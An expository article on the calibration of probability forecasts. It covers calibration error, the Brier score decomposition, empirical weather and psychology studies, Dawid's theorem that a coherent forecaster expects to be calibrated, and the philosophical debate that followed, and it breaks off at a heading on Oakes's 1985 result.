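# Calibration of Probability Forecasts: From Dawid's Theorem to Minimax Rates

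## What it means for a forecaster to be calibrated

Calibration is a standard for judging probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they announce a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they announce. Weather forecasters developed the standard, and psychologists later used it to measure whether people's confidence matches their knowledge. Since the 1980s, statisticians, game theorists and computer scientists have studied mathematically how fast a forecaster can shrink the gap between announced and observed frequencies without assuming anything about the weather.

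A single forecast cannot fail the test, because a 70% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. Miscalibration shows only over many forecasts, for example when it rains on only half of a long run of days marked 70%. The standard is attractive because it can be checked from the forecasts and outcomes alone, without knowing the "true" chance of rain on a given day. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must expect to be calibrated. He also doubted that a "true" chance means much in practice, since defining it would require picking out days alike in every relevant respect, and two forecasters might disagree about which days those are.

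### Bins and gaps

In each of T rounds, the forecaster announces a number between 0 and 1, and then an event either happens (1) or does not (0). T is called the horizon. Rain is the usual example, but the events can be unrelated, such as a shower today and an election tomorrow.

To check the forecaster's record, we group the days into bins by forecast. If the bin for forecast x contains n(x) days and it rained on r(x) of them, the observed frequency of rain is r(x)/n(x). Plotting this frequency against x gives the calibration curve, which lies on the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) reproduces such a plot from the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight. The point at 10% represents 107,962 forecasts, and the forecast events happened 9% of the time.

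A single number for the whole record comes from averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the days. This is the average calibration error:

K = Σ (n(x)/T) · |r(x)/n(x) − x|

The sum runs over every value x that the forecaster used. Multiplying by T gives the cumulative calibration error, and it simplifies nicely, because the n(x) cancel:

T·K = Σ |r(x) − x·n(x)|

The expression inside the absolute value bars is the number of rainy days in the bin minus the number the forecast implied. The cumulative error is therefore the number of surplus rainy days in some bins plus the number of missing rainy days in others.

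Take a record of 100 days on which the forecaster used only two numbers.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days expected | Rainy days observed | Observed frequency | Gap in frequency | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 20 | 40% | 0.10 | 5 |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 33 | 66% | 0.04 | 2 |

The average error is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.07, and the cumulative error is 5 + 2 = 7 days. Without absolute values, the surplus in one bin would partly cancel the shortfall in the other, and the cumulative error would be only 3 days, the difference between 53 rainy days and the expected 50.

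The definition puts forecasts of 69.9% and 70% in different bins, however little the difference matters. A forecaster who never repeats a number over T days therefore has T bins with one day in each. Every observed frequency is then 0 or 1, and the forecaster looks badly miscalibrated even if each forecast was sensible. Empirical studies usually avoid this problem by grouping nearby forecasts, for example by putting everything from .60 to .69 in one bin. Theorists have also devised measures that are less sensitive to small differences between forecasts, but the classic theory uses a separate bin for each exact value.

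### How much of the gap is luck

To judge whether an average error of 0.07 is bad, suppose the forecaster had been exactly right, so that each 30% day had a 30% chance of rain, independently of the others. The number of rainy days among the 50 would still vary around 15, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 3.2 days. The 70% bin has the same standard deviation.

A surplus of 5 days is therefore about one and a half standard deviations, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance roughly one time in six. A shortfall of 2 days is unremarkable. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 2.6 days in each bin, or a cumulative error of about 5, so the observed error of 7 is very weak evidence of miscalibration.

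A miscalibrated forecaster can just as easily appear calibrated. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the experimental literature, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) imagined a seriously miscalibrated assessor who says .2 when she ought to say .35, and .8 when she ought to say .7. In their preliminary simulations, the probability that she would appear perfectly calibrated on a test of 100 items was as high as one half.

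### The Brier score

Calibration is one ingredient of an older and broader measure. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to solve a practical problem at the US Weather Bureau. When an office grades its forecasters, they may start to forecast for the grade and announce something other than what they think will happen. Brier wanted a grade that gave them no reason to do so. His proposal, in the form now usual for yes/no events, is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

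A line of algebra explains why honesty pays. If you believe that the chance of rain is p and you announce c, the score you expect for that day is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

You can't change the second term. The first is smallest when c = p, so by your own estimate you do best to announce what you believe.

In the 100-day record, the 30% bin has 20 rainy days, each with a squared error of (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and 30 dry days, each with a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 12.5. The 70% bin has 33 rainy days and 17 dry days, for a total of 33 × 0.09 + 17 × 0.49 = 11.3. Adding the two totals and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.238.

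How much of that is bad calibration? Within a bin whose forecast is x and whose observed frequency is f, the mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

mean of (outcome − x)² = (f − x)² + f(1 − f)

This is the familiar fact that a mean square equals a squared mean plus a variance. Averaging over the bins, with their shares of days as weights, turns the first part into a calibration term and the second into what the literature calls the refinement score. For the record above:

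- calibration: ½ × 0.10² + ½ × 0.04² = 0.0058
- refinement: ½ × 0.40 × 0.60 + ½ × 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2322

They add up to 0.238, as they should. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, credit the split to Frederick Sanders in 1963 and Allan Murphy in 1972. The calibration term uses squared gaps, so it differs from the average error of 0.07. For yes/no events, the term is never larger than the average error and never smaller than its square (here 0.0049), so if one goes to zero, the other does too.

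The refinement score is the error that remains after each forecast is replaced by the frequency that actually occurred in its bin. Replacing each 30% in the record with 40% and each 70% with 66% removes the calibration term and leaves 0.2322. No other relabelling of the two bins leaves a smaller error, because the remaining error comes from having wet and dry days mixed in the same bin.

Murphy also derived a three-term version, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe in their review. In this version, the refinement score equals the uncertainty of the weather minus the forecaster's "resolution", the ability to sort days into groups with different frequencies of rain. It rained on 53 of the 100 days, so the uncertainty is 0.53 × 0.47 = 0.2491. The bins' frequencies of 40% and 66% are each 0.13 away from 53%, so the resolution is 0.13² = 0.0169. The difference is 0.2322, the same as the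 refinement score. The forecaster's skill was modest by this measure, because sorting the days into two bins removed about 7% of the uncertainty.

### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster can be calibrated with no resolution at all. Foster and Hart use an example in which it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even one. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and is always right. Another announces 50% every day, so all the days fall in a single bin, and it rains on half of them, matching the forecast. (The second forecaster's cumulative error is half a day after an odd number of days and zero after an even number.) Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, and the difference is entirely due to refinement.

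Foster and Hart add the opposite case, a forecaster who announces 75% on the odd days and 25% on the even days. This forecaster has spotted the pattern but is miscalibrated, since it always rains on the 75% days. The Brier score is 0.0625, all of it calibration error. That is lower than the score of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%, and most people would also prefer the miscalibrated one.

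Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that trainees who get feedback only on calibration may learn to announce the long-run frequency every time, which yields excellent calibration but no information. They suggested showing trainees the separate parts of the score instead.

### Weather offices and laboratories

People checked stated confidence against results before the practice was called calibration. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, attached a weight to each of 1,951 predictions. Of those he marked "almost certain", 98.5% came true, compared with 93.8% of those with normal probability and 78.7% of the "doubtful" ones. The predictions he gave more weight came true more often, but the weights were not probabilities, so they could not be compared numerically with the frequencies. Brier's 1950 paper made that comparison for 85 probability forecasts of rain.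 He found that the forecast probabilities and observed frequencies were related, but that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

Lichtenstein and colleagues report that other early results were mixed. In a study published in 1951, eight Weather Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 rain forecasts, and their probabilities were too high across most of the range. The reviewers' explanation was that people more readily forgive a forecaster who made them carry an umbrella for nothing than one who let them get wet. In Hartford, Connecticut, some of a year's forecasts looked too high if the rules were read to exclude a trace of rain, less than a hundredth of an inch, and about right if they were read to include it.

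The US weather service began including rain probabilities in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. Between April 1967 and March 1968, the Weather Bureau collected forecasts from all over the country. Lichtenstein and colleagues show curves from this collection, each based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The mean absolute error was .03 for the period immediately after the forecast and only .05 for the most distant of the three periods. Murphy attributed the improvement over earlier studies to practice and to the forecasts being made on the job instead of in an experiment.

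Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, brought together results from operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that weather forecasters can make reliable probability forecasts of rain and of daily maximum and minimum temperatures. Meteorologists use "reliability" to mean calibration. Each temperature forecast gave a range and a probability, such as a 75% probability that the day's high in Denver would fall between 63 and 67°F. In an earlier experiment by Murphy and Winkler, however, two forecasters gave 241 probabilities that the temperature would fall inside a fixed interval, and these probabilities were consistently too high.

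Subjects in laboratory studies were much less well calibrated than weather forecasters. In the standard task, they answered a general-knowledge question with two possible answers (is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?) and then stated a probability, from .5 to 1, that they had chosen correctly. They were usually overconfident. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of a research contract with the US Office of Naval Research, gives a typical result as a mean confidence of .80 with 65% of answers correct. When people were completely certain, they might be right 80% of the time.

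The pattern depended heavily on how hard the questions were. Across 16 experiments and sub-experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from .65 to .86. Subjects tended to be less confident on harder tests (the correlation between the two figures was .91), but they did not adjust nearly enough, and they were underconfident on the easiest questions. When asked for ranges instead of single answers, people made them far too narrow. Between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside limits that should have excluded only 2%.

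Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that weather forecasters were much better calibrated because of practice, since they announce probabilities every day and soon learn the outcomes, but noted that the research to settle this had not been done. Later evidence in the Perceptronics report also suggests that practice helps. Intensive training with personal feedback improved calibration, while warning people about overconfidence did not. Some of the laboratory result may also be an artefact of the questions, because a short test can easily include too many that mislead nearly everyone, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, for anyone to look calibrated.

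### What a calibrated forecast is good for

Calibration is not skill, but it lets people use a forecast without knowing the forecaster's record. Foster and Hart give the example of a traveller who hears the rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. Locals have learned from experience what the forecast probabilities mean and when to take an umbrella, but the traveller has not. If the forecasts in every city are calibrated, the traveller can follow the same rule everywhere. Most travellers might take an umbrella when the forecast exceeds 70%, and someone who hates getting wet might take one above 20%. The forecaster does not need to know the listener's threshold.

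Suppose getting wet is a loss of 1 and carrying an umbrella is a smaller loss u. Among the days in one bin, always carrying loses u a day and never carrying loses f a day on average, where f is the observed frequency of rain, so it is better to carry whenever f is greater than u. The traveller does not know f and uses the forecast x instead, which leads to the wrong choice only if u lies between x and f. The extra loss is then |f − u| a day, which is at most |f − x|. Summed over the days in every bin, the extra loss from taking the forecasts at face value is at most the cumulative calibration error.

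On the 100-day record, no traveller loses more than the equivalent of 7 soakings by trusting the forecasts, compared with someone who knew in advance the frequency in each bin. A traveller with u = 0.35 leaves the umbrella at home on all 50 of the 30% days and is soaked on 20 of them. Carrying it would have been equivalent to 50 × 0.35 = 17.5 soakings, so the loss is 2.5. The bound covers only the loss from taking the forecasts at face value, so a calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day can still leave everyone much worse off than a skilled one would.

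The same separation is useful inside a firm. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales model was not calibrated, and whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than the model's forecasts implied. When the retailer switched to a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until the purchasing team adjusted. Uncalibrated forecasts are easy to correct afterwards for a fixed batch of cases, but the right correction may change over time.

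### Adversaries and rates

Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster may not be able to guarantee it, and a guarantee is most useful if it holds whatever the weather does. No one can guarantee a low Brier score in this way, because if a fair coin decides the weather, every forecaster scores about 0.25 or worse in the long run. Calibration error has no such floor, since a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated against the coin. But if it rains every day, the same forecast has a cumulative calibration error of T/2 after T days, so its average error stays at 1/2.

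To find out what a forecaster can guarantee, theorists imagine that an adversary picks the outcomes. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of wet and dry days without seeing any forecasts. An adaptive adversary chooses each day's outcome after seeing the past forecasts and outcomes. For example, if it has rained on more than 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, the adversary may send more rain on days when another 30% forecast seems likely. A guarantee against the worst adversary holds for every sequence, including those from markets or elections, where people may well respond to the forecasts.

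The forecaster's one advantage is that it can randomize. A deterministic forecaster computes each forecast from the past record by a fixed rule, so an adversary who knows the rule can predict the next forecast. A randomized forecaster uses the record to assign probabilities to possible forecasts and then draws one, say 70% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. The adversary may know these probabilities but must choose the outcome without seeing the draw. The final error then depends on the random draws, so the guarantees are for its expected value.

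Theorists judge a guarantee by how fast the cumulative error grows with the horizon T, ignoring constant factors. If the error grows in proportion to T, the average error does not shrink to zero and the forecaster fails, as when someone forecasts 50% every day and it always rains. If the error grows like T^(2/3), the average error shrinks like T^(2/3)/T = 1/T^(1/3). The forecaster then becomes calibrated in the long run, but slowly, since halving the average error takes eight times as many days.

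| Horizon T | Cumulative error T^(2/3) | Average error | Cumulative error √T | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | about 32 | about 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The table includes columns for √T because luck alone makes the error grow at that rate. A forecaster who knew the exact chances and, like the one above, used only 30% and 70% would have an expected error of about 5 after 100 days and about 52 after 10,000. When an adversary chooses the outcomes, there are no exact chances to know. The minimax rate is the slowest growth in expected error that a forecaster can guarantee against every adversary. Establishing it requires both a forecasting method whose error never grows faster and an adversary's strategy that forces the error of any method to grow at least that fast.

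## Dawid 1982: a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A minimax guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence of wet and dry days. In 1982, Dawid asked the easier question of what forecasters should think about their own calibration. He considered a forecaster whose beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, even though the forecasts may turn out to be miscalibrated. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster is that sure of being calibrated.

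### Pratt's medians

Dawid credits a special case to John Pratt, who described it in an unpublished seminar paper at Harvard's business school in 1962. Every evening a forecaster names their median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver. Whatever has happened so far, they give a probability of ½ to the temperature exceeding that median. They must therefore give ¼ to it exceeding the median on both of the next two days, ⅛ to it doing so on all of the next three, and so on. To the forecaster, the sequence of "above" and "below" is a sequence of fair coin tosses. This holds even if they think hot days come in spells, because they name a higher median after a hot day.

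Suppose the temperature then exceeds the median on 80 of the first 100 days. The probability of getting at least 80 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is less than one in a billion, so an outsider would conclude that the medians were too low. The forecaster can also learn from this, and will probably raise the next median. But however bad the record, a coherent forecaster must give probability ½ to the temperature exceeding the new median, and so cannot think that it is still too low.

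### The theorem

Dawid extended this to events of any probability and to almost any way of choosing which days to check. His forecaster starts with one probability distribution, Π, over everything that might happen on all future days. Each forecast is the conditional probability, under Π, of the next day's event given everything known so far, and the forecaster never forgets anything. Π can be any distribution, so the events may depend on one another in any way and may differ from day to day.

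Now imagine an inspector who picks a test set of days. The inspector must decide by the end of each day whether the next day will count, using only what is known by then. Dawid calls a selection of this kind admissible. The inspector may use the calendar, yesterday's weather, the forecaster's past errors or the forecast itself, since the forecaster announces it the day before. After k days, let

- n_k be the number of test days so far,
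- f_k be the observed frequency of rain on those days,
- m_k be the average forecast for those days.

Dawid's theorem is that for every admissible selection, with Π-probability one, if n_k → ∞ then f_k − m_k → 0.

"With Π-probability one" means that before the first day, the forecaster gives the statement probability one. The theorem doesn't apply if the test set turns out to be finite.

Calibration follows from choosing the test set by forecast value. Suppose the inspector picks every day with a forecast between 29% and 31%, and there are infinitely many such days. The average forecast on those days must lie between 29% and 31%, so the forecaster is certain that the frequency of rain will end up in that range or arbitrarily close to it. By the same reasoning, a coherent forecaster who gives a 75% interval for Denver's temperature every day must be certain that 75% of the intervals will contain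 the true value in the long run.

The inspector must decide whether to include a day in the test set before seeing whether it rains that day. Otherwise, the inspector could include only dry days, and the frequency of rain in the test set would be zero regardless of the forecasts.

### The proof

Dawid adapted his proof from one in William Feller's probability textbook. It tracks the forecaster's errors on the test days. The error on a day is the outcome minus the forecast, so a 30% forecast has an error of 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it stays dry. Dawid divides the error on the first test day by 1, the error on the second by 2, the error on the third by 3 and so on, and keeps a running total. If y_i is the outcome on day i and q_i the forecast, the total after k days is

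U_k = Σ (y_i − q_i)/n_i

where the sum runs over the test days up to day k. If the first three test days have forecasts of 30%, 30% and 70% and turn out wet, dry and wet, the errors are 0.7, −0.3 and 0.3, and the total is 0.7 − 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.65.

The forecaster's expected error for tomorrow is zero, because the forecast is their probability of rain given everything they know today. The inspector has already decided whether tomorrow counts, so the divisor is also known. The expected change in the total is therefore zero, whatever has happened so far. A running total with this property is a martingale. The usual example is the fortune of a gambler who plays only fair games and may set each stake after seeing the earlier results. If the inspector could see the outcome before deciding whether the day counts, the expected change might not be zero. For example, if only dry days counted, the error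 after a 30% forecast would always be −0.3.

Next comes a bound on how far the total can wander. The changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. A yes/no outcome with probability q has variance q(1 − q), which is at most ¼, and dividing an error by n divides its variance by n². Hence, for every k,

E(U_k²) ≤ ¼ (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …) = ¼ × π²/6 = π²/24 ≈ 0.41

A martingale whose variance stays below a fixed bound converges to a finite limit with probability one, by the martingale convergence theorem. Roughly, if the martingale kept swinging between two levels forever, a gambler could repeatedly buy at the lower level and sell at the higher one, and make unlimited profits from a fair game.

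The last step uses Kronecker's lemma. If the sum a₁/1 + a₂/2 + a₃/3 + … converges, then the average (a₁ + … + a_n)/n tends to zero. If the average error instead stayed near 0.1, the nth test day would add about 0.1/n to the sum, which would then diverge because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … diverges. The average error on the test days is f_k − m_k, so f_k − m_k tends to zero.

Dawid also shows that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^α for every α below ½, where n is the number of test days. The surplus or shortfall of rainy days therefore grows no faster than n^0.51, or n to any other power above ½, which is essentially the √n growth that luck alone produces. If we split the forecasts into a fixed number of bands and compare each band's frequency of rain with its average forecast, a coherent forecaster expects the cumulative error to grow about as slowly as it would for someone who knew the exact chances.

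### A coin model in a Markov climate

How justified this confidence is depends on the distribution Π. In Dawid's example, the forecaster treats the days as tosses of a single coin of unknown bias, and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it has rained on r of the first n days, the forecast for the next day is (r + 1)/(n + 2). After 7 wet days out of 10, the forecast is 8/12, or about 67%.

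If the weather does behave like such a coin, the forecasts approach the true bias and the forecaster becomes calibrated, as they expected. Dawid also gives a more general version. If the forecaster's model includes the true process, data can eventually identify that process, and the prior rules out no part of the model, then under weak further conditions the forecasts will almost certainly be well calibrated. If they don't seem to be, the whole model is in doubt.

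Suppose instead that the weather follows a Markov chain, in which the chance of rain depends only on whether it rained the day before. The chance is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. In the long run, half of all days are wet, and the forecasts settle near 50%.

| Test days | Average forecast | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 50% | 50% |
| Days after a wet day | 50% | 80% |
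| Days after a dry day | 50% | 20% |

The forecaster passes the plain test because nearly all the forecasts fall in one narrow band around 50%. As Dawid points out, almost any weather with a stable long-run frequency of rain would let this forecaster pass. The model's error shows up on the days that follow a wet day. Those days form an admissible test set, so the forecaster had been certain of passing on them too.

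This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the forecaster gave probability zero to every sequence in which rain is more frequent after rain. No amount of data will change that probability. In the coin model only the number of wet days matters, not their order, so after ten thousand days the forecaster still says about 50% on the evening of a wet day.

### Why recalibrating is incoherent

Suppose it rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster who notices this will be tempted to say 40% the next time they are inclined to say 30%, and several statisticians had proposed formal versions of this correction. Dawid objected that the forecaster already knew the record when they arrived at 30%. If 30% is their probability given everything they know, including the record, then 40% is a second probability for the same event on the same information.

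A listener can still coherently read "30%" as 40%, because the listener has their own beliefs about what the forecaster's numbers mean. But correcting the calibration curve may leave other faults in place. In the Markov climate, the forecasts are already calibrated but are still badly wrong after every wet day.

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, reach a similar conclusion without any sequence of forecasts. They consider a correction that depends only on the number announced, such as "whenever I say 20%, read 30%". If exactly one of five equally likely outcomes must happen, each has a probability of 20%, and the corrected probabilities add up to 150%. To keep the total at 100% for any number n of equally likely outcomes, the correction must leave 1/n unchanged. It must also leave every fraction k/n unchanged, because an event consisting of k of these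 outcomes has a probability of k/n. So if the probabilities are coherent both before and after the correction, the correction hasn't changed them.

The proof does not cover corrections that depend on the event as well as the stated probability. A forecaster who predicts rain too often can lower 80% to 70% for rain without doing so for every other event they consider 80% likely. The proof also does not apply if the original numbers were not coherent probabilities, which Kadane and Fischhoff think is often true of answers in laboratory studies. They still advise against a general correction, because the direction of people's errors depends on how hard the questions are, so a correction curve from one test could make the answers on another worse.

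Dawid's charge of incoherence also needs a qualification. Suppose that past weather is the only information, and that a forecaster fixes a recalibration rule in advance and really would bet at the corrected probabilities. Multiplying these probabilities day by day gives a probability for every possible record, so the corrected forecasts come from a distribution, though a different one from Π, and the forecaster is coherent. But the theorem now applies to the new distribution, so the forecaster must be certain that the corrected forecasts need no further correction. Coherence does rule out an unplanned correction made because the record looks bad.

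### Cromwell's rule

The theorem requires the forecaster to give probability zero to something any sensible person thinks possible. To explain how a theory of rational belief could lead there, Dawid went back to its foundations in betting. In that theory, your probability for an event is the price at which you would consider a bet on it fair, whichever side you took. You are coherent if you never consider a combination of bets fair when it is certain to lose.

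Suppose you agree to pay a pound if your forecasts turn out to be miscalibrated in the long run and receive nothing otherwise, so you might lose but can't gain. If you give miscalibration probability zero, you must still regard the bet as fair, and you are still coherent because the loss isn't certain.

Some philosophers and statisticians therefore wanted a stricter principle, under which no possible event may have probability zero. Dennis Lindley called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley suggests that zero probabilities are in a sense unreasonable. The rule needs exceptions, because a dart must hit some exact point on the board, but there are too many points for each to have a positive probability. Dawid's version allows zero only for events that we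 can ignore for practical purposes, such as hitting one particular point. Miscalibration is not such an event, and Dawid was unwilling to give up the rule, so he wrote that "my confidence in the universal applicability of the theory of coherence is shaken."

Dawid proposed that forecasters treat their own distribution Π as provisional, as a hospital would treat a computer system for diagnosis, using it while it seems to work and modifying or discarding it once its predictions clearly conflict with what happens to patients. The forecaster would pick a test in advance, such as calibration over a long stretch of days, and would start to doubt Π if an event with probability near zero under Π occurred. He noted the resemblance to classical significance testing and to George Box's view of science as a series of Bayesian models, each used until it fails.

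Dawid objected that the proposal is incoherent, and that an incoherent forecaster who keeps switching distributions is not certain to be better calibrated than a coherent one who doesn't. The conflict would disappear if some distribution gave forecasts that adjusted to their own past performance and stayed calibrated whatever happened. Dawid thought this doubtful but not impossible. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) ruled it out.

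### How much coherence asks of people

In a comment printed with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but disputed Dawid's interpretation of it. He wrote that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one is coherent, although the rest of us expect them to be proved wrong soon. Internal consistency was never supposed to make beliefs accurate, so it is no surprise that it permits misplaced confidence. This is a good answer to anyone who takes the theorem as evidence that coherent forecasters are well calibrated, but Dawid's objection was that coherence requires the confidence rather than merely permitting it.

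Kadane's second point was that nobody has a distribution like Π. To write one down, a forecaster would have to list every fact that might ever bear on the weather, including scientific theories that don't exist yet, and say in advance how each would change the forecast, which Kadane considered impossible in practice. But if someone did manage it, he didn't find their certainty of being calibrated unreasonable. They would only be believing that in the infinitely distant future they will have learned everything about the next day's rain except what is irreducibly random. (The theorem doesn't need this much, since a forecaster who never sees a barometer can still expect to be calibrated.) And since they would have already decided how to respond to every possible record, he saw no reason for them to change anything when one of those records appeared.

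This suggests a less dramatic reading of Dawid's paradox, in which real forecasts only approximate the conditional probabilities of some distribution, sometimes poorly. If it rains on 40% of the days a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, they can conclude that they have been reasoning badly. Dawid's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the forecasts are exactly those conditional probabilities.

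Kadane also asked which finite record should persuade a forecaster of miscalibration, since no finite stretch of days settles a long-run limit. This objection is weaker because the proof has a finite version. If every day counts as a test day, the variance of the average error after T days is at most 1/(4T). By Chebyshev's inequality, the forecaster's probability that the average forecast and the frequency of rain differ by more than 5 percentage points is therefore at most 100/T. After 10,000 days that is 1%, and sharper inequalities give a far smaller bound. So a coherent forecaster must also be nearly certain that the two will be close over a long finite record, and a bad enough record gives them the same reason for doubt that Pratt's medians did.

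Lad (1984), in *The Calibration Question*, argued that a limiting frequency has no bearing on how to judge the probability of any particular event. He redefined calibration as a property of a person's entire body of opinion and showed that every coherent opinion has it. A subjectivist can then attribute some bad experiences to luck, but must weigh that explanation against the possibility that their own knowledge was inadequate. The definition removes Dawid's conflict but has a serious drawback, since it counts Kadane's odd-and-even forecaster, who is coherent, as well calibrated.

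The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld concluded in 1985 that long-run calibration with feedback is useless for choosing between coherent forecasters, because each assigns probability 1 to being calibrated. He is right about the calibration that forecasters expect before they see any outcomes. But once outcomes are in, two coherent forecasters can have very different calibration records, and an outsider can compare them.

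### Forecasting without feedback

Everything so far assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. In most laboratory studies, people answered a whole set of questions first and learned the answers later, if at all. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the mathematics of both situations. A coherent person who gets feedback always expects to be calibrated, but without feedback this depends on how the person thinks the events are related. If the events are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the person's beliefs, the person expects to be well calibrated if and only if they regard the events as independent.

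For example, before a quiz of several hundred questions, you might think it equally likely that the quiz is hard and you will get about 60% right, or that it is easy and you will get about 80% right. Your probability of being right on any one question is 70%, so you say 70% every time. You are coherent, yet you are almost certain that your score will not be close to 70%. With feedback, you would soon notice which kind of quiz it was and move your forecasts towards 60% or 80%.

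A bad calibration curve on one test therefore doesn't prove incoherence. But luck with the difficulty of the questions should raise some scores and lower others. You still expect to average 70% over many quizzes, so the example can't explain why people in study after study score below their stated confidence. Kadane and Lichtenstein likewise suspected that the findings of overconfidence were sound, although nobody had checked whether the subjects saw the questions as independent. However, they thought that training people to be calibrated might be misplaced effort.

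Harrison (1977) argued in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* that people who are unsure of their own calibration will never see any two events as independent. The height of the Eiffel Tower has nothing to do with the freezing point of mercury, but if the same person estimates both, a mistake about one may be a sign that they are also wrong about the other. Dawid accepted that this self-doubt makes sense for a batch of unrelated questions. A coherent forecaster who gets daily feedback has no reason for it, because the next forecast already takes any such sign into account.

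### Is the certainty arrogant?

Philosophers returned to the paradox three decades later. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, used a very weak test with only two bands, one for forecasts of at least 50% and one for those below. He proved that every deterministic forecaster fails this test on typical sequences of weather.

"Typical" is used here in its topological sense, which can be defined by a game. Two players take turns adding as many days as they like to a growing record of wet and dry days. Failing sequences are typical if the second player can make the final infinite sequence fail the test whatever the first player does. On each turn, the second player adds a wet day whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise. Each such day adds an error of at least 0.5 to one of the two bands. If a band has an average error of zero after 1,000 days, another 1,000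 of these days in that band bring the average to at least 0.25. On every turn, the second player continues until one band has an average error of about that size, so the average errors cannot tend to zero in both bands.

Belot was responding to an earlier exchange between Mark Schervish and Dawid. Schervish had shown in 1985 that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many sequences. Dawid replied that the sequences on which every computable system fails must still be sparse, since every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them, taken together, probability zero. Belot found that these sequences are typical by the topological standard. Bayesians must therefore be certain that they will succeed, even though they can prove that success is rare by that standard.

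Belot's companion paper, *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), extended the charge from calibration to learning in general ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose that a forecaster must judge whether the weather will eventually become wet forever or dry forever. No finite record can settle the question for an open-minded forecaster. An adversary can show dry days until the forecaster thinks permanent drought more likely than not, then mix in rain until they think it unlikely, and then start again. The forecaster then keeps changing their mind forever. This is what typically happens in the topological sense, yet the forecaster gave it probability zero at the start. Belot described the argument as related to Dawid's objection but sharper, and concluded that Bayesian theories of rationality require a kind of arrogance.

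The argument assumes that topological typicality should guide our expectations, and there is good reason to doubt this. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, point out that someone who believes a coin is fair is certain that the frequency of heads will approach one half, yet the sequences in which it does so are topologically negligible. If typicality had to guide our expectations, we could not believe that a coin is fair.

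Nielsen and Stewart think this example doesn't refute Belot's argument, which requires only that some doubt be permissible, not that anyone actually doubt. The standard theory rules out such doubt. The later paper *Pride and Probability* limits this criticism by sorting questions by complexity. For several natural classes of question, a Bayesian's convergence to the truth is topologically typical, and failure is typical only for some sufficiently complex questions.

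Nielsen and Stewart's own reply develops an idea of Adam Elga's. They drop countable additivity, the assumption that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had rejected it as a general requirement because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. If each ticket has the same positive probability, the total is infinite rather than one, and if each has probability zero, the total is zero. Without the assumption, each ticket can have probability zero even though some ticket is certain to win. Elga showed that a coherent person can then give a positive probability to never converging to the truth, even where such failure is typical.

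This permits the modesty that Belot wanted, but it doesn't change what Dawid's forecaster must believe about a finite number of days. Dawid also assumed countable additivity, but believed that dropping it would not change his general conclusion. The finite version of the proof supports him, since it never uses the assumption. A forecaster who drops it may admit that their forecasts could be miscalibrated in the infinite long run, but must still give a probability of at most 1% to a gap of more than 5 points over 10,000 days.

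## Oakes and Dawid 1985: no fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence

In 1982 Dawid left open whether some coherent distribution could give forecasts that stay calibrated whatever the weather does. In 1985 Oakes argued in a one-page paper that none can. The result applies to every deterministic rule for forecasting from past weather, even one that corrects for the forecaster's own record, because each such rule gives the forecasts of some coherent distribution.

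### Oakes's example

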